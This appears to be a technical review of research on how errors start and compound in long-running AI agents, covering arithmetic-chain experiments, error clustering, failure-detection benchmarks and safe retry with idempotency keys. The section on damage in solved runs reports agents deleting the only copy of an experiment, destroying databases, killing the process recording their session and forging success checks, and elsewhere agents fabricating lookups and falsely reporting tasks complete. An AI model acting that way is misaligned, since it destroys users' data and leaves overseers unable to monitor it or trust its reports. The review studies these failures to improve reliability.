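To test the assumption directly, Zhao ran four preregistered experiments with a simple chain of arithmetic. The model receives a starting value x₀ and two lists of numbers, a and b, and has to calculate

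xₖ = aₖ xₖ₋₁ + bₖ

for each step k. All the values are single digits. A 24-step task is exactly the first 24 steps of a 48-step task, so the model faces the same calculations in both. Each experiment used 100 new chains, with eight runs of each at every length.

| Experiment | Steps compared | Length of the longer task | Drop in success on those steps (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, pilot | First 24 | 48 | 15.5 points (10.7 to 20.1) |
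| Qwen3-8B, replication | First 24 | 48 | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Same chains, the model's recommended settings | First 24 | 48 | 12.8 points (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Qwen3-8B, search for the cause | First 24 | 48 | 9.5 points (5.1 to 14.1) |
| gpt-oss-20b | First 48 | 96 | 31.5 points (26.0 to 36.7) |

In the pilot, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when they were the whole task, but in only 72% when 24 more followed. The prefix assumption, that performance on early steps doesn't depend on how many steps follow, failed in every comparison. In the replication with recommended settings, the first six steps were unaffected, but the failure rate in steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% if the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% if it continued.

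To find the cause, Zhao gave each model the longer lists but asked for only the first 24 values. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists accounted for most of the effect, although they added only 144 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads) to the input. Asking for more values made little difference. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the effect, and asking for more values also mattered. Longer lists may make the right entry harder to find, or they may do harm by leading the model to write more (Qwen3-8B's output grew by 42%), but Zhao's data can't separate these explanations.

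In at least some of the chains, the failure rate was also higher in the second half of the run. If the rate were constant, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, it was about 50 percentage points lower. This comparison doesn't need the prefix assumption, since it uses two points in the same run.

Methods that use only final results exaggerated the rise. With recommended settings, one such method gave a k of 7.45 for Qwen3-8B, but 4.20 when Zhao applied it to the steps within each run. Some of that gap may come from the method, which tended to overestimate k in simulations. Still, a gap in this direction would be expected if early steps are harder in longer tasks, and it casts doubt on the values of k above 1 in METR's data.

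It is uncertain how far these results carry over to agents, because both models are small and used no tools, and the task is artificial. It is also unclear whether agent tasks that take people longer begin with longer inputs. Zhao suggests that benchmark designers find out by recording at fixed points whether each run is still correct and by including some tasks at two lengths.

Splitting the arithmetic task helped. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value of x₂₄ and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the failure rate in each block of six steps fell to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as in an ordinary 24-step task. The new task had shorter lists, and the model no longer had its earlier reasoning in its input, so either change could explain the improvement. The model also restarted from a correct value, whereas an agent that restarts from its own unchecked result may carry an earlier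 mistake into the new task.

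## How one mistake leads to others within a run

Qwen3-8B did well on the second half of the arithmetic task when it started from a correct value, but agents usually have to continue from their own earlier output, whether or not it is correct.

In the Lisbon run, the agent misreads 14 May as 15 May. This is a *root* error, meaning a new mistake. The seat hold and hotel booking that follow are *inherited* errors, because the agent correctly uses a date that is already wrong. The airline's and hotel's replies both repeat "15 May", so the input then contains three matching dates. All three come from the same misreading, although they look like independent confirmation.

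A wrong belief can also cause actions that would otherwise not have happened. If the traveller mentioned a dinner in Lisbon on the evening of the 14th, the model might conclude that the traveller will miss it, then email the host to cancel.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent builds an intermediate database table but fails to exclude deleted records. Every later analysis uses that table, so every total is too high, even though the later queries contain no mistakes of their own.

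### When errors in the input cause new ones

Mistakes in a model's input might cause errors even on steps that don't rely on them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tests this with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

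Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but by turn 15 Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, which a constant error rate can't explain.

Accuracy could have fallen because the input grew longer or because it contained errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect, so length alone reduced their accuracy little. But their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it happens because language models learn by predicting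 likely continuations of a text, and after a long list of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation.

Thinking models, however, write out their reasoning before they answer. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. In this task it doesn't need to, because the input contains the dictionary and every word so far, so a model can recalculate the total from scratch. An agent that has booked a hotel for the wrong night can't disregard the mistake, because the booking still exists.

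Later work suggests that thinking doesn't remove the problem in general. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on maths, science, code and puzzles, giving them failed attempts in the input. Their new solutions stayed close to the failed ones, usually even when the input labelled those attempts as incorrect. The effect was strongest in small open models, but frontier models also did worse. gpt-oss-20b's answers got worse when it repeatedly revised them.

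Removing earlier turns from the input also removes the errors in them, but studies disagree on whether this helps. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns, models without thinking stayed accurate for longer. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested tasks such as keeping several account balances up to date. Success fell faster with task length when the input contained only a carried-over state and the latest turns. In Sinha's task, the next total depends only on the previous one, so older turns are dispensable. Mittal argues that shortening the input also removed earlier reasoning that the models still needed. Mittal's nine models were older ones, such as GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, and both studies used artificial tasks.

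Sinha and colleagues asked models to recheck the previous total on every turn, with mixed results. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled the context window sooner and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.

### Mistakes in 2,518 agent runs

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) follows mistakes through runs on more realistic tasks. It covers 1,851 runs of tasks in a command-line terminal (which the paper calls "computer use"), 565 runs of bug fixing in real software, and 102 runs of biological data analysis. The software and computer-use agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Coder 480B and Kimi K2. The biology agents used some newer models, including GPT-5.5. Software runs averaged 28 steps and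 computer-use runs 33.

A step counted as wrong only if the agent committed to a decision rather than just reading something, the decision was wrong on the evidence available at that point, and it led away from any path that could still solve the task. Two people independently looked for the first wrong step in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two had an agreement score of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Every step has a label in the software and computer-use runs, but the science runs have a label only for the first mistake.

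| | At least one wrong step | No step marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Task solved** | 343 runs | 808 runs |
| **Task failed** | 779 runs | 588 runs |

Rahman and colleagues use "recovery" to mean that an agent solves the task after making a mistake. Agents recovered in about 31% of the runs that contained a mistake.

Annotators marked no step wrong in 588 of the failed runs, or 43%. Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as building up through several weak decisions, with no single turning point. The labels alone can't establish this, because they would look the same if the annotators had overlooked a mistake. Either way, the findings about first mistakes don't apply to these runs.

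#### Root and inherited errors

Language models then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software and computer-use runs by type and judged whether each was a root error or an inherited one. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetition, made up 45% of all mistakes, but only 35% of them were root errors. Reasoning errors, such as a false assumption about a file, made up 11% of all mistakes, and 69% of them were root errors. Reasoning and planning errors together accounted for 46% of first mistakes.

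Many of the bad commands follow from a false belief several steps earlier, so a developer who only counted error types would wrongly conclude that the agent needs help with commands. The share of root errors fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Agreement between two judge models on which errors were inherited was only moderate (0.64 on the same scale), so the direction of this change is more reliable than the exact figures.

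#### Runs that look finished

In 38.5% of the runs with a first mistake, the agent never acknowledged in its written reasoning that anything had gone wrong. In 72.6%, the agent carried on regardless, for instance by adding new faults, repeating the same action or declaring the task done. Both happened in the same failed run in 13.7% of cases. When the agent did acknowledge a mistake in its reasoning, it was usually after an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, it acknowledged the mistake in only about one run in seven.

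Annotators also labelled the last step correct in about 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs. This includes runs with no step marked wrong, which necessarily end on a correct one. Without those runs, the figure is roughly 70%. Anyone who looked only at the end of a failed run would therefore probably find nothing wrong.

### How much errors cluster

In the software runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

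A Markov chain with two states, "correct" and "wrong", shows what these rates imply. Let a be the chance of a wrong step after a correct one, b the chance of a wrong step after a wrong one, and w the long-run share of wrong steps. Over a long run, the agent must enter the wrong state as often as it leaves it:

(1 − w) × a = w × (1 − b), so w = a / (a + 1 − b).

For software, w = 0.030 / (0.030 + 0.596) ≈ 4.8%. If the first step has the same 3.0% risk of error as a step that follows a correct one, the chance of 20 correct steps in a row is 0.97²⁰ ≈ 54%. The independent-step model from the previous section, with the same 4.8% of steps wrong, gives 0.952²⁰ ≈ 37%.

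| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run share of wrong steps | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Chance of 20 clean steps | 54% | 34% |
| The same, if errors were independent | 37% | 9% |
| Average wrong steps in a 20-step run that contains any | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| The same, if errors were independent | 1.5 | 2.5 |

When errors cluster within runs, more runs have no errors, but the others have more of them. This is better for users who can discard a bad run, but worse for those whose agent has been sending emails throughout it, because discarding the run doesn't unsend them.

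Rahman and colleagues don't state which runs the step-to-step rates cover, but they report that 4.3% of all labelled software steps and 10.9% of all labelled computer-use steps were wrong, close to the chain's 4.8% and 11.2%. If only runs with a mistake were counted, about 10% of software steps would be wrong. The rates therefore probably cover all the labelled runs, including the successful ones, so the chain can't be used as a model of a failing run.

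Clustering also doesn't prove that one error causes the next. Errors could be independent within each run, with an error rate of 50% in 8% of runs and 1% in the other 92%. Pooling all the steps would still give a 41% chance of a wrong step after a wrong one and a 3% chance after a correct one, almost exactly the software figures, because most wrong steps would come from the 8% of runs with the high error rate. Averaging failure rates over easy and hard tasks misleads in the same way.

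Labelling rules can also produce clusters of wrong steps. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) had annotators mark every later step that depended on a mistake as wrong until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated. This is a sensible way to label inherited errors, but it guarantees that wrong steps follow wrong steps. Rahman and colleagues judged each decision on the evidence available at the time, which should reduce this effect, but some of it may remain because they drew on step labels from earlier datasets.

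Sinha's experiment is better evidence of cause and effect because it changed only the errors in the history. The software and computer-use figures show that the clustering in real runs is large, but they don't show how much of it comes from self-conditioning, inherited errors or task difficulty.

### Damage in runs that count as solved

Rahman and colleagues also looked for unsafe actions in all the runs, including successful ones. Their main judge model flagged 65. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% the agent didn't acknowledge any risk. The most common were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13).

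In one run, the agent was building a project when the disk filled up. It cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and then finished the build. The benchmark scored the task as solved. Another agent killed the process that was recording its own session. Many of these actions happened late in long runs, when the agent was short of disk space or other resources.

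Of the 65 actions, 54% occurred on steps that annotators had labelled correct. The labels concern progress on the task, so a step that frees disk space by deleting someone's experiment can be labelled correct. A search for suspicious text patterns would have missed 77% of the actions.

Only 3 to 14 of the 1,151 solved runs, depending on the judge model, contained an irreversible, destructive action. The audit also found agents that had faked success with placeholder results or forged checks, mostly on open-ended tasks with no automatic test to catch the deception.

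### Finding the first mistake

If a checker could find the first mistake soon after it happened, the agent could go back before later steps depended on it. Rahman and colleagues released 1,423 of their labelled runs as a benchmark called TRAVERSE and asked six frontier models to find the first mistake in completed runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on software runs, at 27%, and GPT-5.5 scored highest on computer-use runs, at 32%. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the first mistake about half the time. The best score on the science runs, which are much shorter, was 63%.

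Judging only whether a software run contained a mistake was easier. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the faulty runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had no mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 raised somewhat fewer false alarms but caught only 32% of the faulty runs.

Rahman and colleagues then trained a small model, Scout, to label every step. Because most steps are correct, a checker can look good by approving everything. To prevent this, the larger part of Scout's training score multiplies the share of correct steps it approves by the share of wrong steps it catches. Approving everything on a faulty run therefore scores zero for the steps, whereas averaging the two shares would give 50%. A smaller part of the score depends on whether Scout is right about the run as a whole.

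Scout found first mistakes more accurately than the frontier models, although it has far fewer parameters (4 billion). It can also choose between several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the attempts it chose succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% for those chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so Scout's lead over Gemini is about five tasks. On SWE-bench Verified the gain was small, with 78.0% for Scout's choices and 76.8% for the best single agent.

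Like pass@k, choosing among finished attempts suits code better than bookings, because five attempts at the Lisbon trip would leave five charges on the traveller's card. To prevent that, Scout would have to raise an alarm during the run, and these experiments didn't test how well it does so.

### Evidence that agents left unused

An agent often has the information it needs to correct a mistake. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed multi-agent runs and looked in each for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. In the 88 runs from the Who&When collection, that fault typically occurred 18% of the way through. The wrong output, or the end of the run, came a median of 5.5 steps later, about two thirds of the run's length. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a lookup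 the agent never performed.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 32 of these, the evidence was present when the fault occurred. Agents acted on it in only 7 runs. In 41, it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but continued as before. In one of those 19, an agent responsible for checking noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

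Even when something flagged a problem, the repair tended to be superficial. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Only four responses removed part of the wrong state, and none removed all of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the agent repeated the same loop in a different form.

A Claude model made these judgements too, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of how well it agrees with human annotators on the same questions. They compared its choice of the earliest fault with existing human labels for the step that decided the failure. The two were within one step of each other in 52 of 88 runs. Claude's choice was earlier in 37 runs, which is reasonable when looking for the earliest fault, and later in 11. Contradicting evidence is also easier to spot in a run that is known to have failed.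 Without successful runs for comparison, it is impossible to tell how often agents ignore such evidence and still succeed.

A run can derail even when its individual decisions are simple. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business that Backlund and Petersson introduced in 2025, runs exceed 20 million tokens. According to Wang and colleagues, every model in the original tests had runs that derailed because the agent misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop. That result describes models from early 2025, but it still illustrates how one mistake leads to others. An agent that mistakenly treats an order as delivered can then make a series of reasonable decisions about stock it doesn't have.

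### Better feedback or a better model?

Rahman and colleagues conclude that recovery from a mistake depends on the task and on feedback from the environment, not on the harness. Their main evidence is a comparison of software agents with computer-use agents. Software agents failed to acknowledge their first mistake in 76% of runs but solved the task in 72%, because a failing test exposed the problem and a passing one confirmed the fix. Computer-use agents usually acknowledged their first mistake but solved the task in only 19% of runs. Within each group, acknowledging the mistake changed the success rate by at most two percentage points.

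A rough calculation shows how much recovery could matter. For a 20-step computer-use task, the chain predicts that 34% of runs will be clean. If all clean runs succeed and 19% of the rest recover, 46% succeed overall. Reducing the rate of new errors from 5.3% to software's 3.0% would raise this to 63%, while raising recovery to software's 72% instead would raise it to 81%.

This calculation overstates how well clean runs do, since many of them failed. More importantly, it doesn't show that feedback would produce the higher recovery rate. Software and computer-use tasks differ in many ways besides feedback, and the bugs may have been easier to fix. Rahman and colleagues describe their findings on recovery and the contrast between domains as directional.

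Whether an agent recovers from an error also depends on the model. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents working on websites and in desktop applications. The agents fixed 725 of them without help, usually within two or three steps. On desktop tasks where all three models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 43.8% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 52.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64.4%. Because the tasks and applications were the same, better feedback probably doesn't explain the 20-point gap between the two Claude models.

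Duan and colleagues counted an error as fixed even if the agent later failed the task, which is why their rates are higher than Rahman's for computer use. Agents completed the task 60% of the time when they fixed all their errors, but only 18% of the time when they fixed some of them, about the same as when they fixed none (21%).

A more accurate model can correct a smaller share of its own errors when it has no outside information. Chen and colleagues describe a comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model, with 94% accuracy, corrected 16.7%. One likely reason is that a stronger model's remaining errors are the hard ones. The strongest model still made far fewer mistakes overall, so its lower correction rate was no reason to prefer GPT-3.5.

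*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing feedback directly. In the study, agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right entry for each square. The researchers froze 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value, changed the record, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from exactly the same point. They then measured how many of the next few unfinished squares, usually including the wrong one, were right at the end.

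| What the record contained | Squares right at the end |
|---|---|
| The original history | 50% |
| The same, plus a note with no useful information | 51% |
| The same, plus a true note naming the error and giving the correct value | 66% |
| A rewritten history in which the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

In the last row, the grid still held the wrong value. The history contained the right answer but made the square look finished, and the models did worse than with no change. Removing errors from a history can therefore be harmful when the errors remain elsewhere. Sinha's experiment couldn't reveal this risk because nothing outside the input was wrong.

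The helpful note contained the correct value, which a real harness often doesn't have. In a separate set of runs, a note that identified the error without giving the correct value had no clear effect. A note with only the correct value kept most of the benefit. Most of the improvement was on the square named in the note. Telling an agent only that something is wrong may therefore help little. This fits the replans in Wang's study that changed the next action but kept the false belief.

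Duan compared different models on the same tasks, while Pakhomov gave the same models different information. Both the model and the information mattered, but no study here varied the two together, so the evidence doesn't support ranking one above the other. Wang, Bai and colleagues argue that stronger models alone won't fix long runs, but they inferred this from the kinds of failure in older models such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, not from testing stronger ones. A developer who has to use an existing model can still change the feedback it receives.

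Feedback such as a success message can accurately report that a value was saved without indicating whether it was the right value. Pakhomov and colleagues took their frozen runs from a larger set in which agents had declared the task finished 1,074 times. In 393 of those cases, the grid contained a wrong value that a success message had correctly confirmed as saved.

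## State transitions that go wrong: stale, partial and uncertain results

A message confirming a save gives an agent only part of what it needs to know about a state transition. A full definition has three parts. A *precondition* has to be true before the action, a *postcondition* should be true after it, and the agent receives some *evidence* of what happened. For the card charge in the Lisbon booking, these are:

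- Precondition: the flight still costs $420 and the room $360, and the traveller hasn't already paid for this trip.
- Postcondition: the traveller's card has exactly one charge of $780 for the trip.
- Evidence: the payment company's reply, with a reference number for the charge.

In the notation of the first section, the precondition is a test on the state xₖ, the postcondition is a test on xₖ₊₁, and the evidence is the observation oₖ₊₁. The agent sees only the observation, so it can miss a failure of either test.

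| What goes wrong | Example | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition stops being true after the agent checks it | The airline raises the fare to $560 just before the charge | A normal receipt for $780 |
| Only part of the action completes | Two travellers split the cost, and the payment company charges only one card | An error or a timeout |
| The outcome is unknown | The connection drops after the agent sends the request | A timeout |
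| The result is wrong but looks normal | The payment company charges an old card and reports success | A normal receipt |

Agents often act without first checking the precondition. *From Evidence to Action* includes 131 tasks in which the agent had to establish certain facts and then take one action, such as refunding a duplicate charge. The facts had to concern the right record, so reading the amount of one charge didn't count as evidence about another. Across ten pairings of a model with a harness, between 37% and 67% of the runs in which the agent acted had it acting before establishing the facts. The rate was 39% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and 46% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. When agents gathered the evidence first, nine of the ten pairings succeeded at least 93% of the time.

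The researchers also made one decisive record unavailable in 43 of the tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash still acted in about half of these runs.

### When the check is out of date

Even a thorough check shows only what was true when it was made. Programmers call the gap between a check and the action that relies on it *time of check to time of use*, or TOCTOU. Agents tend to have long gaps because at least one model call, and often several steps, come between the check and the action.

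The problem is much older than AI agents. In October 2025, a stale check in ordinary software helped cause a large outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*, several copies of one program maintained the internet addresses of a database service, DynamoDB. One copy was running slowly and kept applying an old plan after its check had gone stale. Another copy detected the old plan and deleted it, which removed every address for the service in one region. Other AWS services that depended on DynamoDB then failed. The whole event lasted from 11:48 p.m. to 2:20 p.m. the next day, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

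*Mind the Gap* (2025) looks for time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaws in agents, where the state can change between a check and the action that relies on it. It lists every ordered pair of an agent's tools and asks GPT-4o which pairs could form a risky check and action. If a run reaches one of these pairs, the harness can stop and alert the user, or replace the two tools with a single tool that does both jobs. According to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), these measures and rewritten prompts together cut the share of runs with a TOCTOU flaw from 12% to 8% on 66 tasks. If each task was run once, the number of flawed runs fell from about eight to five, which is weak evidence of a benefit.

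The gap can also fall inside a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies web browser agents, which look at a page, choose a button and click it. The page may change before the click, so that the click does something the agent didn't intend. The paper reports that this weakness was common across the ten open-source browser agents surveyed.

Combining a check and an action in one tool shortens the gap, but doesn't close it if the tool still sends two separate requests. A *conditional* request closes it, because the service tests the condition at the moment it makes the change. For example, an agent could ask the airline to sell the seat only if the fare is still $420. This works only when one service controls both the fact being checked and the change. The payment company can't make its charge conditional on the fare, because it doesn't know the fare.

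### When only part of an action completes

Some tools make many changes in response to one request. If an agent asks a database to add six rows and gets a timeout, the database may have added three. Repeating the request would duplicate those three, and giving up would leave three missing. The agent should find out which rows exist and send only the others. (A later section covers reversing the completed part instead.)

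*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and MAI-Code 1.1 Flash on a simulated database that stored the first half of each batch and then timed out. Agents created duplicates in 25% of runs. They created none when the harness intercepted repeated requests and looked up the existing rows first.

This remedy works only if the tool reports the result for each item. A reply such as "three of six completed" doesn't show which three, so the agent can't safely send the rest.

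### The card charge that times out

Suppose the harness asks the payment company to charge $780 and gets no reply. The company may never have processed the request, may still be processing it, or may have charged the card and lost the connection before replying. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* points out that restoring the connection doesn't show whether the original request succeeded.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) scores an agent's decision by working out its result in each possible situation. The tasks come from software development, but the method also applies to the card. A *request identifier* here is a code that lets the payment company recognise a repeated request.

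| Agent's decision | Charges if the company never processed the request | Charges if it is still processing | Charges if only the reply was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the same identifier | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a new identifier or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified only when a valid identifier protects it or the evidence shows that the original request has ended, had no effect and can't have one later. A blind retry that happens to produce one charge is still unjustified, because the agent had the same evidence as in situations where the retry would have produced two charges.

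### What looking it up can settle

After a timeout, the obvious response is to check the list of charges. Li tested how well this works in 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The table shows how often an agent caused a duplicate of any kind.

| Model | Duplicates when a lookup could reveal the outcome | Duplicates when the request was still in progress |
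|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% |

The best models nearly always checked whether an action had gone through before retrying it, which prevented duplicates when only the reply was missing. When the request was still in progress, the check found nothing, and the models sent it again. The few actions that accepted identifiers, including card charges, were rarely duplicated. Most duplicates came from actions that didn't accept them, such as emails and deployments.

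All of Li's tasks ended with an instruction to do everything exactly once. Without it, the duplicate rate across six models rose from 12% to 22% when a lookup could show whether the request had gone through, and from 58% to 71% when the request was still in progress.

Li also proved that no strategy based only on lookups can always avoid duplicates. If the original request never ran, an agent that is certain to finish the task within time T of the timeout must resend the request by then. Now suppose the original request is merely slow and takes effect after T + λ, where λ is the delay before a change shows up in a lookup. Until the agent resends, every lookup gives the same result as if the request had never run. The agent therefore resends it in this case too, and the action happens twice.

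A lookup is enough to tell whether a request took effect if the service guarantees that it will do so within some time Δ or not at all. The agent can then wait Δ + λ after sending the request, where λ is the longest the lookup can lag behind, and check once. If the payment company processes every charge within five minutes and its list is at most two minutes behind, an empty list seven minutes after the request shows that no charge went through. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

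Waiting may not prevent a duplicate if the agent waits for only part of the total delay. In Li's tests, slow requests took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent them, and the search of sent emails lagged by 120 seconds, so an email could leave at 90 seconds and appear in the search at 210. An agent that waited the documented 120 seconds after the error would often search too early. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending created a duplicate, and in nearly all of these cases the lookup lagged in this way.

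When some requests took up to two hours, waiting an hour before the lookup raised the share of runs with no omission or duplicate to 84%. With identifiers, the share was 92% and the average run took less than a minute.

An out-of-date lookup can be worse than none. Frontier models duplicated 31% of actions when the lookup lagged and 28% when it was up to date, but only 13% when they had no lookup and usually asked a human operator. Li's simulated operator always knew the truth, so asking a person may help less in practice. GPT-6 Sol also asked for help less often when it was told the harness would check before any retry. Its duplicates from slow requests rose from 50% to 71%, because the harness couldn't detect requests in progress either.

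Finding a charge is usually stronger evidence than finding none, if its reference matches the trip. A $780 charge with a different reference doesn't show that the trip was charged. Even a matching charge doesn't rule out a second one if the agent has already retried and the retry is still in progress.

Users can't rely on the agent's final report to reveal the problem. In Li's main experiment, the agent reported that it had completed the task in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

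### Request identifiers

An action is *idempotent* if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a seat to 12A is idempotent, but charging a card $780 isn't. The harness can make the charge idempotent by sending an *idempotency key*, a code such as "lisbon-payment" that identifies the request. The payment company stores the key with the result, and if another request arrives with the same key, it returns the original result without charging the card again. This also works when the original request is delayed and arrives after the retry, because only the first to arrive charges the card.

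Li made identifiers available for every action that would otherwise create a duplicate when repeated. Duplicates from slow requests fell from 61% to 9% across four models, and duplicates when the network delivered one request twice fell from 74% to 7%. No client can fix a double delivery afterwards, because the agent receives only a normal success message.

An identifier prevents a retry from creating a duplicate only if the agent reuses it. In Li's tests, none of the 432 retries with the original identifier created a duplicate. In another 56 retries, the first attempt had no identifier, and 68% of these retries created duplicates. In two more, the model made up a new identifier, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both created duplicates.

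Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid identifier and a second one that didn't belong to the request. When the prompt called the second one a "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the valid identifier in only 10 of 40 decisions, used the wrong one in 11 and left 19 unresolved. When the prompt called it an "Alternative key string", Luna used the valid identifier in 39 of 40. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time with either wording. The tests ran with reasoning switched off, which may have made Luna more sensitive to the wording.

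#### When the model rewrites its request

A harness can create identifiers itself, but some methods can give a retry a different identifier from the original request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a harness that calculates each identifier from the agent, the type of action, the content of the request and the approximate time. An exact copy sent soon afterwards gets the same identifier. But if the model changes "Your trip is booked" to "Your booking is confirmed" before retrying an email, the identifier changes and the traveller receives two emails. A retry that falls into the next time period also gets a new identifier.

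Such rewriting is common. In Kraishan's fault tests, described below, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row after 12% to 22% of faults, but made three identical calls after fewer than 2% of them.

*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) warns that identifiers based on content can also block legitimate actions. For instance, a user may want to add $20 to an account twice, and the second request would look like a repeat.

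Li recommends that the harness assign one identifier to each intended action and replace any other identifier the model supplies. The harness should also save the original request and resend it unchanged. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that Stripe returns an error if the model alters the amount but keeps the identifier. The error prevents a second charge but leaves the outcome of the first unknown.

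#### Expired identifiers and other gaps

Services keep identifiers for a limited time. Stripe may delete one after 24 hours and, once it has, treats any later use of it as a new request. An agent that times out on Friday, waits for a manager's approval and retries on Monday could therefore charge the card twice, even if it reuses the correct identifier. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) gives a test for payment software: the longest possible delay between two attempts must be shorter than the time the service keeps the identifier. Stripe advises customers to stop retrying after 24 hours and investigate the original charge.

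The service itself can also be at fault. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) examines software that records decisions about agents' actions. In one test, a database saved a record just before crashing, and the caller received an error. According to the code, the software would then have released the identifier, so a retry would have created a second record. Saving the record and the identifier together, so that both succeed or neither does, would prevent the duplicate.

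Some harnesses retry automatically before the model sees the error. In Li's tests, three automatic retries without identifiers cut the share of runs with no omission or duplicate from 72% to 50%.

Identifiers prevent repeats, but an agent trying to recover can still take the wrong action, such as deleting a correct record that it mistakes for a duplicate. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* therefore recommends comparing the resulting state with the task instead of only searching the log for repeated calls.

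### Choosing the next action

After a timeout, an agent may be able to look up the result, wait, retry, continue with an unrelated part of the task, reverse a step or ask a person for help. In October 2026, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, tested ways of choosing between these options. Their program keeps a set B of all the states that fit the evidence so far. After action a and observation o, the new set is

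B′ = {f(s, a) : s is in B, and a would produce o in s},

where f(s, a) is the state that action a leads to from state s.

At first, B doesn't know whether the company never processed the card charge request, is still processing it, or has made the charge. If an up-to-date lookup finds no charge, B knows the charge hasn't been made yet, but the company may still be processing the request. B can safely retry only if such a lookup, made after the processing limit, finds no charge.

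The program blocks any action that would break a rule in even one state in B, however unlikely. It certifies a task as complete only if the goal holds in every state in B and will still hold after all pending requests take effect.

The first experiment covered 37 simulated situations, including expired identifiers, slow lookups and partly completed batches. A planner that looked several actions ahead completed and certified 28 of them. Three simpler methods, two of which followed fixed rules, also completed and certified 28. The planner took 9.5 seconds to choose its actions, compared with about 0.14 seconds for each rule-based method.

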